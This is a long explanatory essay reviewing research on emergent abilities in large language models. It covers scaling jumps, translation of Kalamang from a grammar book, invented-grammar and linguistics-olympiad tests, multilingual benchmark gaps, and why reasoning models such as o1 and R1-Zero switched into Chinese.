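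Later research supports Wei on this point. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models' performance on two multiple-choice exams during training. One was MMLU, which covers 57 subjects. Performance rose sharply once the pretraining penalty, or loss, fell below a certain level. The same pattern appeared in accuracy, the probability of the right answer and the Brier score. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, concludes that the choice of metric explains some but not all of the reported jumps.

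Whether an ability appears at a given size also depends partly on chance. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. They repeated the training hundreds of times, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. At many sizes the networks fell into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly failed, and the groups remained distinct under a continuous measure of error. As size increased, the share of successful runs rose gradually. A researcher who trains only one model of each size, as is usual for large models, will see a sudden jump when one model fails and the next happens to succeed.

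They found the same split on MMLU. They reset the last layer of a model with 0.5 billion parameters in 80 different ways and trained each version further on news text mixed with exam questions. When exam questions made up 10% of the text, some versions scored near zero and others scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options. The versions near zero had not learned to reply in the multiple-choice format. The jump was real, but much of what the successful versions had learned was to answer with one of the options.

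Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied how networks change internally during training. In one task, the model had to continue a sequence that had already appeared once in the prompt. The probability it gave the right token stayed very low for much of training and then rose sharply, earlier on average in larger models. At the same point, parts of the network that control which earlier tokens it uses switched from weighting those tokens almost equally to a clear pattern for copying. When the researchers inserted the new patterns into the version saved just before the jump, they recovered most of the improvement. The network had therefore changed suddenly, though it had only learned to copy.

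Size may also matter because small models forget. The Decoder's *Researchers pinpoint why larger language models pick up skills* reports that Huang and colleagues mixed rare artificial tasks into training data. Small models briefly learned from each example, then lost what they had learned as more common material changed the same weights. In some of the experiments, only the larger models learned tasks that made up 0.25% of the data. Bengali's share of PaLM's data was about a tenth of that. The same forgetting could explain why the small PaLM models hardly learned Bengali, although the language has much more in common with the rest of the data than an artificial number task does.

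Another problem, raised by Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues in *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?*, is that many of the 2022 tests gave models worked examples, so the scores also reflect in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes their conclusion that the supposed emergent abilities come from in-context learning, memory and knowledge of language. If that is right, many of the jumps may be a single improvement that shows up in many tests. That would make the list of new abilities less impressive, but a skill that helps with so many different tasks is itself fairly general.

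### Seeing it coming

Wei wrote that he knew of no substantial evidence that smooth measures could predict exact-match scores. For a while, results supported this. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) found that performance on a task usually followed no predictable pattern as models grew.

van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, have since found a way to get information from models that score near zero. They make the test easier by degrees, for example by showing a model part of a worked solution. With enough help even small models get some answers right, and extra help raises scores in much the same way as extra size. In simplified form, they fit

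accuracy = σ(aC + bH + d),

where C is the logarithm of the training computation, H is the amount of help, σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1, and a, b and d are constants. Setting H to zero gives a forecast for the original test. In one experiment the subject was school mathematics problems, and the help came from a stronger model that had the solution, whose preferences for the next token the researchers blended with the small model's. The forecast came within 3 percentage points of the 25.9% scored by a model trained with a thousand times more computation than any they had used for the fit. The standard method was 13 points too low. Across several model families and tests, the new method cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

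Models also seem to acquire skills in a fairly regular order. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (Neubig, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.81 between the orders in which different models reached set levels of accuracy on simple tasks. Models mostly learned combined skills after the component skills.

All of this requires someone to have thought of the task beforehand. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's pretraining losses in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for the newest models. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability the models gave the correct next token rose only from 37% to 40% and then to over 45%. Pachocki wrote that it was not at all clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For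 Common AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI's models began to answer long-standing open questions in mathematics after an upgrade to a model with a loss of about 0.76. Pachocki expects more new abilities to appear at a loss of about 0.7 but doesn't know what they will be.

But pretraining loss doesn't reflect many of the improvements in a model's abilities. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2 was little better than GPT-4 on this measure, despite coming almost three years later. He attributes nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between to training after pretraining and to reasoning models. If developers deliberately trained a skill after pretraining, its appearance is not evidence that it emerged untrained, even if it looked sudden from outside.

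### Capability and intelligence

In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell argue that the debate about sudden jumps uses the wrong idea of emergence. They use the word as complexity science does, for cases in which a system's parts organise themselves so that a much simpler description predicts what the system does. Engineers, for example, can describe flowing water by its pressure and density without tracking each molecule. Emergence in this sense doesn't require a jump in ability, and a jump isn't enough to prove it. A program that works only once the programmer has added the last loop improves abruptly, but nobody would call that emergent. In their view, researchers have to find the new organisation inside the network to establish that a capability is emergent.

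Emergent intelligence requires more than emergent capability. A calculator contains many efficient methods but cannot draw an analogy between them or adapt one to a new purpose. Physicists did this when they carried the inverse-square law from gravity to electrostatics and acoustics. The three authors call this doing "more with less". In 2025 they argued that LLMs had shown emergent capability at best. They compared LLMs' abilities to those of calculators and denied that a gifted mathematician is just a vast collection of calculators. The comparison looks weaker now that models have answered open questions in mathematics, which no collection of calculators could do, but solving problems would not by itself meet the three authors' standard for intelligence.

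The shape of a scaling curve can't settle this dispute. Baherwani and colleagues found a sudden change that amounted to copying, and a general method could improve gradually as models grow. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that AGI had already arrived. They accept that abilities may grow smoothly and base their argument on how broad those abilities are.

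Testing a model outside the range of its training is more informative than testing within it. In the addition experiment by Zhao and colleagues, single-layer networks added numbers of familiar lengths perfectly but failed on longer ones, however wide the networks were. Some deeper networks succeeded on the longer numbers, but tests on familiar lengths alone could not have distinguished them from the single-layer networks.

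## Experiments with languages the model has never seen

PaLM's training data contained Bengali, so its ability in Bengali could not show what a model can do beyond its training. A language absent from the training data is a cleaner test. If a model can translate it, the vocabulary must have come from the prompt, and the grammar came either from the prompt or from languages the model already knew.

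Researchers use several methods to try to ensure that a model hasn't seen the test language. They choose a language that hardly anyone has written down, keep puzzles secret until the test, respell a real language so that the model won't recognise it, or make up a new one. Existing invented languages may still appear in the training data. *ConlangBench* (Jeong, Yi and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 21 of them, including Esperanto and Klingon, whose websites and fan communities may well have supplied training text. Models also did better on languages that resemble known ones. When translating into English, ten open models had an average chrF++ score of 35.2 on languages that borrow their vocabulary from natural ones, such as Interlingua, but only 14.5 on languages with words made up from scratch, such as Klingon. (chrF++ is a variant of chrF that also counts matching words and word pairs.)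 A model trained on English can guess that Interlingua's "dignitate" means "dignity" without learning any Interlingua.

### A grammar book in the prompt

The best-known experiment with an unseen natural language is *Machine Translation from One Book* (Tanzer and colleagues, 2023), which used Kalamang, a language of Indonesian Papua with about 200 speakers. Aycock, Stap and colleagues criticise much about the experiment in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (2024), but they accept that LLMs had not trained on Kalamang and note that its first grammar appeared only in 2022.

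The model translates short sentences between Kalamang and English, in both directions, with some or all of the test's reference materials in its prompt. These are the grammar book (about 500 pages), a list of Kalamang words with their English meanings, and 375 sentence pairs, according to *Cartridges* (2025), a paper on long prompts that uses the same test. Many of the book's examples are glossed, meaning that the linguist who wrote it labelled every part of the sentence. In a sentence about a dog eating a fish, for instance, "bal" has the label "dog", "sor" has "fish", and a further label identifies the ending "-at" on "sor" as an object marker.

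*Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (Shaw, Mee and colleagues, 2025) reports the scores for translation from English into Kalamang. The original experiment scored 45.8 chrF, using workarounds because the book was too long for the models of the time. A linguist who did not speak Kalamang scored 57.0 with the same materials. In 2024 Google put the whole book into the prompt of Gemini 1.5 Pro, which accepted up to a million tokens, and the model scored 59.1.

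By this measure, Gemini did slightly better than the linguist. However, *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* (Petty, Goe and Linzen, 2026) describes the models in both studies as falling short of the human. The scores above cover only one translation direction and one automatic measure, so the paper may be referring to different results. The comparison is weak either way. Aycock and colleagues point out that the original test had only 50 short, easy sentences in each direction, that the linguist may have learned from the test sentences during the test, and that Google had the linguist rate both Gemini's translations and their own.

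A safer conclusion is that the materials made a large difference. When Aycock and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Flash, a cheaper relative of the Pro model, translate into Kalamang with no materials, it scored 11.0 chrF++. Replacing each English word with its entry in the word list scored 18.9. Gemini had evidently learned almost no Kalamang before it was given the book, and with the book it scored 34.4.

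### Where the gain came from

To check whether Gemini had studied the grammar and applied it, Aycock and colleagues split the book in two. One part contained the example sentences and phrases with their translations, and the other contained everything else, mostly explanations of the grammar. They gave Gemini each part separately and had it translate 100 sentences in each direction.

| Material in the prompt | Length in words | Into Kalamang | Into English |
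|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Examples only | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |

The explanations make up four fifths of the book, but adding them to the examples did not improve translation into English. They added 3.6 points for translation into Kalamang, which Aycock and colleagues attribute to vocabulary. Across all their prompts, the score rose with the share of the test's words that appeared in the prompt, and the whole book did about as well as its vocabulary predicted. The explanations alone doubled the score into Kalamang, but they almost inevitably include Kalamang words, and the plain word list scored 29.1.

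The example sentences also contain some grammatical description, in their glosses. Gemini scored 26.6 translating into Kalamang when given the examples without glosses and 33.7 when given them with glosses, nearly as much as with the whole book. Some of that gain must come from the word meanings in the glosses, but some may come from grammatical labels, such as the one for objects. The experiment is therefore good evidence that Gemini gained little from the book's prose, but weaker evidence that it gained little from grammar.

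Aycock and colleagues also trained a small conventional translation model on the book's sentence pairs, which took about an hour on one graphics processor. It scored 34.2 translating into Kalamang, almost the same as Gemini with the whole book, so a model can reach that score without using the book's grammatical explanations.

The pattern held for Nepali and Guarani, which appear in LLM training data, but not often. For Guarani, the full grammar book lowered scores. Gemini scored 26.6 when translating into Guarani with no materials, 25.8 with the book's examples, 22.2 with the whole book and 19.3 with the explanations alone. For Nepali, the differences were under a point. Shaw and colleagues cite another study, in which GPT-4 Turbo translated 16 languages. Adding the full grammar book to a dictionary and example sentences made its translations worse in all but three cases. In their own experiment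 with Kanuri, a language spoken by about 9.7 million people in and around Nigeria, sentence pairs were also the most useful material.

Grammatical description did help with tasks that were directly about grammar, when it came in a convenient form. Aycock and colleagues replaced the book's explanations with a list of the language's general features, such as its word order, from a linguistic database. They gave Gemini pairs of Kalamang sentences, one genuine and one with its words swapped or shuffled, and asked it to pick the genuine one. With the list and the examples, Gemini was up to 3 percentage points more accurate than with the examples alone, and up to 8 points more accurate than with the whole book. When Gemini had to write the glosses itself, the list raised its accuracy from 45.4% to 46.1%, a gain too small to mean much on a test of 97 sentences.

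A more recent experiment shows that models can learn to use such materials better. In *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026) gave small open models prompts with dictionary entries, sentence pairs and grammar passages for a range of little-used languages. They trained some copies to reproduce correct translations and others by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries several translations and training strengthens whatever led to the better ones. They then tested both groups on translation into five languages outside this training, including Kalamang. A model with 4 billion parameters scored an average of 18.3 chrF before training, 9.2 after learning to reproduce correct translations and 26.8 after reinforcement learning. Reproducing correct translations had mostly taught the model the languages it practised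 on, and it became worse at using the materials for a new one.

In Kalamang, the model trained by reinforcement learning scored 34.6. The researchers repeated the training and the test with one kind of material missing each time. The score fell to 26.3 without the dictionary and 27.3 without the sentence pairs, but only to 33.2 without the grammar passages, so the book's prose still contributed very little. This may be partly because the researchers selected two passages for each sentence by looking for matching sequences of characters, which is a sensible way to find a word or a similar sentence but a poor way to find the grammar rule a sentence requires.

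### Rules without examples

Kalamang can't show whether models are able to follow a grammar when they have nothing else to go on, because its grammar book is full of examples and was written for linguists rather than learners. Petty and colleagues removed both problems by generating languages from formal rules. Each of their rules has two halves, one for each language. The paper illustrates this with a fragment of English and Japanese:

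- VP → ⟨VB NP, NP VB⟩
- VB → ⟨open, akemasu⟩
- NP → ⟨the box, hako wo⟩

In the first rule, a verb phrase (VP) is a verb (VB) followed by a noun phrase (NP) in English, and a noun phrase followed by a verb in Japanese. To translate "open the box", one looks up the two parts and reverses their order, which gives "hako wo akemasu".

Both languages in the experiment used newly invented words such as "rutsal", so no model could have seen them before. The prompt included the rules and a sentence to translate, but no example translations, and an answer counted only if it was exactly right. OpenAI's GPT-5 was almost perfect with the smallest grammars and the shortest sentences. A model that could only imitate examples would have failed, because the prompt contained none.

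GPT-5's accuracy fell sharply as the grammars grew from hundreds of entries to the several thousand that a human language needs. It also fell on sentences longer than about 20 words. GPT-5 was no less accurate with a language that puts the object first and the subject last, as fewer than 1% of the world's languages do, than with one that uses English word order. The models' most common errors were to choose the wrong word, make one up or leave one untranslated. They seemed able to apply a rule for word order but lost track of entries in a long list. Word endings were also harder, and GPT-5 did worst when translating from a language whose verbs never change into one whose verbs agree with the subject.

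Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot (2025), in *Explicit Learning and the LLM in Machine Translation*, reached a similar conclusion using languages made by disguising Latin and French with cryptographic methods. Models learned from explanations of the grammar, but less as the grammar became more complex. Training on worked solutions helped considerably, though the benefit carried over poorly to unfamiliar kinds of grammar.

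Both studies contradict the idea that LLMs can't use grammatical rules at all. They are compatible with what Aycock and colleagues found with Kalamang, where the rules were scattered through hundreds of pages of prose and the examples were easier to use.

### A puzzle, plain and disguised

In linguistics olympiads, which are competitions for school students, contestants instead get some words or sentences with their translations and have to work out the rules themselves. *LINGOLY* tests LLMs on 1,133 such problems in more than 90 mostly little-used languages. It also poses the questions without the information needed to solve them, to detect answers that came from memory.

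Here is a small puzzle in the same style. These Turkish words come in pairs:

| Word | Meaning | With ending | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ev | house | evsiz | without a house |
| diş | tooth | dişsiz | without a tooth |
| kol | arm | kolsuz | without an arm |
| tuz | salt | tuzsuz | without salt |
| süt | milk | sütsüz | without milk |
| kitap | book | kitapsız | without a book |

The Turkish for "lemon" is "limon". How does one say "without lemon"?

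The ending for "without" has the consonants s and z, but its vowel varies. It is i after e or i, u after o or u, and ü after ü. "Kitap" contains two vowels, i and a. If the ending depended on the i, it would be "-siz", as in "dişsiz", but it is "-sız", with a dotless ı, which is a separate vowel in Turkish. So the ending must depend on the last vowel of the word. In "limon" that is o, so the answer is "limonsuz".

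A model that has learned Turkish can give this answer without looking at the table. Khouja, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *LingOly-TOO*, prevent this by exchanging letters throughout a puzzle. If we swap s with k, z with m, l with b, n with d, t with p, i with u, and e with o, "tuzsuz" becomes "pimkim" and "limonsuz" becomes "buzedkim". The puzzle requires the same reasoning, but knowing Turkish no longer helps. The letters can't be exchanged at random, because e and i take the same ending and must stay paired. Khouja and colleagues therefore wrote separate rules for each of their 82 puzzles, and two olympiad medallists confirmed that a sample of the disguised versions could still be solved.

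The best models answered about 59% of the questions correctly in the original spelling, but none got more than 48% when the spelling was disguised. GPT-5 had the highest score. The drop was largest for widely used languages, reaching nearly 60 percentage points for puzzles in Japanese, Finnish and Italian. It also appeared in five puzzles that were unpublished at the time of testing, so the models had mostly relied on their knowledge of the languages rather than memorised answers.

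Odd spelling makes a puzzle somewhat harder for people too. Khouja and colleagues gave six of the easier puzzles to 172 people, each of whom saw either a plain or a disguised version. The disguise lowered people's scores by 5.7 points. On the same puzzles, models' scores fell by 8.6 points on average, but those of reasoning models fell by only 5.8. The results on easy puzzles therefore give no reason to think that reasoning models depend on memory more than people do. The trial didn't cover hard puzzles, and GPT-5's score dropped from 81% at the easiest level to less than 31% at the hardest. In *Think Fast* (2026), four olympiad medallists estimated that a set of problems takes about 8 minutes at the easiest level and 75 at the hardest.

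The models were also inconsistent. Khouja and colleagues made up to six disguised versions of every puzzle, and GPT-5's score fell to 29% when they counted only the version of each puzzle on which it did worst. Occasional slips would lower such a score even for a solver with a sound method, but probably not by this much. Some errors look like failures to find the rule. In Ulwa, a language of Nicaragua, "kahma" means iguana, and "your iguana", said to several people, is "kahmanama", with the marker "mana" inside the word. Claude Opus 4.1 answered "kahmana". A measure that counts matching letters, such as chrF, would score this answer highly, although the model used the wrong marker and put it in the wrong place.

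### Stating the rule

A correct answer doesn't show how a model found it, so some researchers ask models to state the rule itself. *Large linguistic models* (Beguš, Dabkowski and Rhodes, 2023) tested models on 30 problems about sound patterns, each with 40 invented words. The models had to say which sound changes, what it changes into and where this happens, for example that t becomes d between two vowels. Three graduate students in linguistics graded the answers. In the 2025 revision of the paper, OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, did far better than GPT-4 and two other models that did not write out their reasoning first. Linguistics textbooks are full of such analyses, so o1 was applying a method from its training to words that were not in its training data.

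The most demanding test so far used secret puzzles and expert graders. In July 2026, 255 students from 46 countries competed in the International Linguistics Olympiad. In *The IOL-AI Challenge*, Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues (2026) also gave the five individual problems to LLMs. Members of the official jury graded five sets of answers without knowing which system had produced them. They used the same criteria as for the students and awarded points for explanations as well as answers. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 79.5 points, above the gold medal threshold of 70 and enough for fourth place had it been a contestant. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 60.5, enough for silver.

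Earlier studies consistently found that even the best models struggled with such puzzles. Smaller open models still struggle, though the leading proprietary ones no longer do. Sánchez and colleagues took the answers of four mid-sized open models and used the solutions to pick the best answer to each question. The combination got only 20.3 points, and more than half of the students scored higher.

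All five languages have short Wikipedia articles, and large web collections contain small amounts of text in two of them. But prior knowledge doesn't explain the results. In multiple-choice tests, GPT-5.6 Sol identified real words from the five languages 75% of the time and Claude Opus 4.8 only 52.5%. Guessing would give 25%. Yet Claude did much better on the puzzles, with an automatic score of 75.1 against 52.2. Removing the names of the languages and the background information did not significantly change the score of any of the seven models tested this way. It did lower the average score on Yélî Dnye, spoken in Papua New Guinea, but that name contains a clue, because "dnye" means "language" and one of the questions depended on that word.

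The jury noticed that students tended to build one compact analysis of the whole problem, while the models often worked from one question to the next. In the Yélî Dnye problem, Gemini's explanations for the earlier questions derived the names of objects from colour words, but in answer to a later question about how the colour words are formed, it correctly explained that some of them come from doubling another word. The researchers had asked for a separate explanation with every answer, which makes contradictions more likely. But the models also missed some broad patterns. None identified a short "-a-" that appears in certain past-tense verbs in Komnzo, another language of Papua New Guinea, though some students did.

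A gold-medal-level score on these puzzles is hard to explain as recombined training text. The prompt didn't describe the grammar, and the answers included forms that weren't in the prompt, so Claude must have found regularities in the examples and extended them to new cases. If this counts as matching patterns between examples, then the students were matching patterns too. GPT-5's results on small invented grammars show that a model can also work from a description alone. Neither result shows that a model can learn a whole language from a book, which would require handling thousands of words and rules together, which GPT-5 failed to do.

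The models had already learned a great deal about how languages work in general, and some of this probably helped them decide which rules to try. Claude and Gemini used terms such as "iambic feet" in their explanations, and open models compared the family terms of Sakurabiat, a Brazilian language, with those of related languages. The students also brought prior knowledge, since most of them prepare by solving past problems. Several teams in the challenge trained small open models on past problems too, but this brought no improvement.

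## Models in use: uneven skill across languages and unrequested switching

Invented grammars and olympiad puzzles test how well a model handles an unfamiliar language. People who use a model in their own language usually want to know how much worse it performs than in English. The size of that drop also bears on the dispute about where skills come from. If a model's knowledge in each language came only from text in that language, it should answer far fewer questions correctly in Yoruba, which has little text, than in English.

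OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains an early measurement of how a model's skill varies by language. The company translated the MMLU exam into 26 languages with Microsoft's software. GPT-4 scored 85.5% in English, 73.2% in Bengali and 62.0% in Telugu, its weakest language on the list. Its Bengali score was higher than the 70.0% that its predecessor, GPT-3.5, had scored in English.

The list left out some languages in which GPT-4 was much weaker. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports scores on a grade-school science test translated into five African languages. GPT-4 scored 89.7% in English, 31.7% in Yoruba and 27.4% in Amharic. Most of the questions have four options, so in Amharic GPT-4 did little better than guessing. GPT-4o, released a year after GPT-4, scored 65.8% in Yoruba and 71.4% in Amharic.

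### How far the gap has closed

By 2026, the gap on translated exams had become small for most languages with a large written record. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.6 in February, it compared several companies' models on Global-MMLU, a version of the exam in 42 languages. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 Pro |
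|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 92.9 | 93.9 | 94.4 | 93.1 |
| 15 widely written languages | 91.0 | 92.2 | 92.9 | 91.5 |
| 14 in the middle, including Bengali and Telugu | 90.2 | 91.6 | 92.5 | 90.9 |
| 12 with little text | 83.8 | 85.5 | 89.4 | 87.2 |
| Weakest language | 76.7 (Igbo) | 80.8 (Igbo) | 86.2 (Yoruba) | 82.4 (Yoruba) |

Telugu, which had trailed English by 23.5 points in GPT-4, was now in a group that trailed it by about two or three. Most of the remaining large gaps were in African languages.

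Newer models have reduced those too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, reports an average of 94.0% over all 42 languages, about what Opus 4.6 had scored in English alone. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* has the most recent figures, for Claude Fable 5.2, and gives each score as a percentage of the model's English score. Fable 5.2 reaches 99.2% in Bengali and 98.5% in Yoruba. By the same measure, GPT-4 had reached 86% in Bengali, though on a different translation of the exam and with different prompts. Cheaper models are further behind, and Claude Haiku 5.5 gets only 87.0% in Yoruba. *Multilingual support* covers just 15 of the 42 languages and omits Igbo, the weakest language for both Claude models in the table above.

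Giving a model's score in another language as a percentage of its English score makes the remaining difference look smaller than it is to a user. Gemini 3 Pro's score in Yoruba is 91% of its English score, but it gets about two and a half times as many questions wrong in Yoruba (13.8%) as in English (5.6%). GPT-4 also made about two and a half times as many errors in Telugu as in English. Models now make far fewer mistakes in every language, but a speaker of a model's weakest language may still meet more than twice as many as an English speaker.

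Tests by other researchers also show larger gaps. *M-GATE* (2026) tracked translation scores across successive model releases. The average rose from 0.33 to 0.51 for languages with little text and from 0.82 to 0.85 for widely written ones. The first group is catching up quickly, partly because scores for the second have little room left to rise. But even the best recent models score about 0.74 on the first group, which is lower than an average model scores on French or Spanish.

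*Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) has models translate a text through a sequence of languages and back into the original. Gemini 3 Flash scored 93.0 on sequences of widely written languages and 79.4 on sequences of languages with little text, where the next-best model scored 64.4. Mistakes accumulate with each step, so the scores understate how well a model does on any single translation. However, the test requires models to write in each language, whereas a multiple-choice exam in Yoruba only requires them to read Yoruba and pick a letter.

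Performance in less widely written languages depends considerably on which model people can afford. *HealMed* (2026) tested 14 models on medical questions. In Thai, Swahili and Zulu, the proprietary models averaged between 79% and 84%, while no open or medically specialised model averaged more than 60%. The best of these, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, scored nearly 22 points lower in the three languages than in widely written ones. *LoWAgent* (2026) found the same division in tasks on websites. When the instructions were in a language other than English, performance dropped less for GPT-5.6, GPT-6 and Gemini than for open models. For most models, the drop was largest in Amharic.

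The gap may be shrinking partly because knowledge spreads between languages by itself as models improve, and partly because developers work on particular languages. Anthropic said in February that it had an active research effort to improve Claude in languages with little text, and other developers have the same commercial reasons to do so. Outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from such work.

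### What a translated exam measures

When translation software garbles an exam question, the model can lose a point it might have earned with a competent translation. This was a particular risk for GPT-4's test in 2023, because translation software tends to be worst in the languages with the least text, so its errors would have made the gaps between languages look larger. Translated exams also keep their original subject matter. A good score on questions about American law in Bengali doesn't show that the model knows what a Bengali speaker would want to ask about.

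Several groups have therefore had native speakers write questions from scratch. Over 350 researchers in more than 65 countries contributed to *Global PIQA* (2025), a test of everyday common sense in 141 language varieties. Large proprietary models did quite well on average, and open ones generally did worse. OpenAI worked with 261 Indian experts on IndQA, which has 2,278 questions in 12 languages on subjects such as food, law and literature. Anthropic's comparison in February included another Indian test, MILU, meant to cover culturally grounded knowledge. Gemini 3 Pro scored 95.0% on it in English, 93.7% in Bengali and 96.3% in Hindi. Translated American questions therefore don't fully explain the small gap on Global-MMLU, at least for the large languages of India.

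The foreign content of a translated exam is useful, though, in the dispute about how models generalize. Hardly anyone has written about American law or college chemistry in Yoruba, so a model that answers such questions in Yoruba almost as well as in English must be getting most of the facts from text in other languages. The exam is a much larger version of the pizza question from Google's 2022 demonstration, and similar scores in both languages are hard to reconcile with the idea that a model keeps a separate stock of patterns for each language.

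The models in these tests could write out their reasoning before they answered. A model can therefore translate the Yoruba question into English, answer it in English and report the result, as a student taking an exam in a second language might. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 7 points higher on Global-MMLU with extended reasoning than without it. Some of that gain surely comes from working through hard questions more carefully, and the figure doesn't separate this from the effect of translation. If a model does translate, its score shows that it can reach its English knowledge through translation, but not that the knowledge is equally available in both languages.

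### Facts that stay in one language

Most facts on MMLU appear in many texts, often in several languages, so rarer facts make a stricter test. *ECLeKTic* (2025) uses facts that probably appear in only one language in a model's training data. It selects subjects that have a Wikipedia article in only one of 12 languages, then tests the model on facts about them in all 12. The model gets no documents or worked examples, so the answer has to come from its weights.

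An invented item shows how this works. Suppose that only the Bengali Wikipedia has an article on a certain village school, and that it gives 1911 as the year the school opened. The tester asks in Bengali when the school opened, and the model answers "1911". The tester then asks the same thing in English. If the model answers "1934", it can't be because it never learned the date, and it is unlikely to be because it can't read a simple English question. The fact was in the weights, but the English question didn't bring it out. (A wrong answer in Bengali as well would tell us only that the model didn't know the school.)

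One can also put the Bengali article in the prompt and ask the question in English, which is a much easier task. *Crosslingual Capabilities and Knowledge Barriers in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2024) calls the contrast between the two tasks a "crosslingual knowledge barrier". Models translated well when the text was in the prompt, but did significantly worse on questions in a language other than the one in which they had learned the answer. The paper found this in 15 models, across 16 languages and three sets of questions.

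A person who speaks both Bengali and English well would rarely give the right date in one language and a wrong one in the other. People tend to forget the wording of what they read and remember what it was about, so someone who has read that the school opened in 1911 can usually say so in any language they speak. There are exceptions, such as a chemist who may not know the name of a compound in the language they speak at home. A bilingual speaker quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's AI Reasoning Model 'Thinks' In Chinese Sometimes* (2025) prefers Chinese for arithmetic but switches to English for topics first learned in English. These exceptions involve missing words or ease of use rather than conflicting facts.

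The failure counts most directly against the claim that the model understood this particular fact, in the sense of understanding that requires a world model. If the model had represented the school as a thing with a date attached, it should have been able to give the date when an English question identified the school. Either the model has no such representation, or the English name doesn't lead to it. The second possibility is plausible because the name looks different in Bengali script, and the model may never have seen the two versions together. Researchers can't distinguish these cases from questions and answers alone, so they have to look inside the network.

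The barrier counts less against general intelligence. Someone with an unreliable memory can still reason well about whatever they remember, and a model that fails to recall the school's date may still use it correctly once it is in the prompt. But fluency in 40 languages doesn't show that all 40 draw on a single body of knowledge, though enthusiasts often infer that it does. The results on translated exams show that some knowledge does cross between languages. Common facts seem to cross well, while rare ones often don't. The tests of the barrier used models from 2025 or earlier, so current models may fail less often, especially when they can reason before answering.

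### Reasoning in Chinese

In January 2025, users of OpenAI's reasoning model o1 noticed that it sometimes reasoned in Chinese without being asked to. One user, quoted by Gizmodo, had exchanged more than five messages with o1 pro, none in Chinese, before Chinese appeared in its reasoning.

Observers had several explanations. According to TechSpot, the AI researcher Ted Xiao pointed to the outside companies that AI developers pay for expert examples of reasoning. If Chinese speakers wrote many of those examples, o1 could have picked up the habit from them. Others thought the model might be using whichever language suited the problem. Matthew Guzdial of the University of Alberta doubted that the model distinguishes languages at all, since to the model "it's all just text". Luca Soldaini of the Allen Institute for AI told TechCrunch, in remarks that Slashdot reprinted, that nobody outside OpenAI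 could verify any such explanation, because the company disclosed so little about how it built o1.

The Chinese company DeepSeek disclosed much more about a similar case that same month. Its model R1-Zero learned to reason by reinforcement learning, without first imitating worked solutions, and it mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. A program rewarded correct final answers, so training strengthened whatever led to them, and the reward did not depend on the language of the reasoning.

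A small calculation shows how this can produce mixing. Suppose that a model makes eight attempts at a problem, five in English only and three that mix in some Chinese. Two of the English attempts and two of the mixed ones are correct. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. A common method, which DeepSeek used, gives attempt i the weight

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m) / s,

where rᵢ is its reward, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Here both m and s are 0.5, so each correct attempt has a weight of +1 and each wrong one a weight of −1. The mixed attempts then average +0.33 and the English ones −0.2. Training will, on balance, push the model toward mixing, though nobody has rewarded mixing as such. If the same thing happens on thousands of problems, a slight tendency can become a habit.

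*The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) observed this in successive versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model during reinforcement learning, using mathematics problems in English. Among attempts at the same problem, those that switched languages earned higher rewards on average than those that didn't, and the measured rate of mixing rose from 25% to 100% during training. This fits the calculation well, but it doesn't prove that switching caused the better answers, because reinforcement learning strengthens anything that tends to accompany success.

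*Beyond English-Centric Training* (2025) reports that a model trained by imitation on Chinese solutions kept to Chinese 99.7% of the time. Models trained by reinforcement on Chinese or German problems, with no reward for language consistency, kept to the language of their training 0.0% of the time. Imitation teaches a model to copy the language of the solutions along with the method, but rewarding only the answer does not discourage switching languages.

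The reward also explains where the switching occurs. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that models mix languages while they reason but mostly give the final answer in the user's language, because developers train the answer to suit the user and leave the reasoning unconstrained. The models mixed languages more on harder tasks, for example more in college mathematics than in elementary mathematics. Reinforcement learning is therefore the likely cause of o1's switching to Chinese as well, although only OpenAI could confirm it.

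### What consistency costs

To reduce language switching in R1, the successor to R1-Zero, DeepSeek added a second reward equal to the share of words in the reasoning that were in the intended language. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) tests this reward on a smaller model with 7 billion parameters. Language consistency gradually declined during training without the reward but remained stable with it. The reward left performance in mathematics about the same and slightly reduced performance in coding. DeepSeek accepted the loss because people found the output easier to read.

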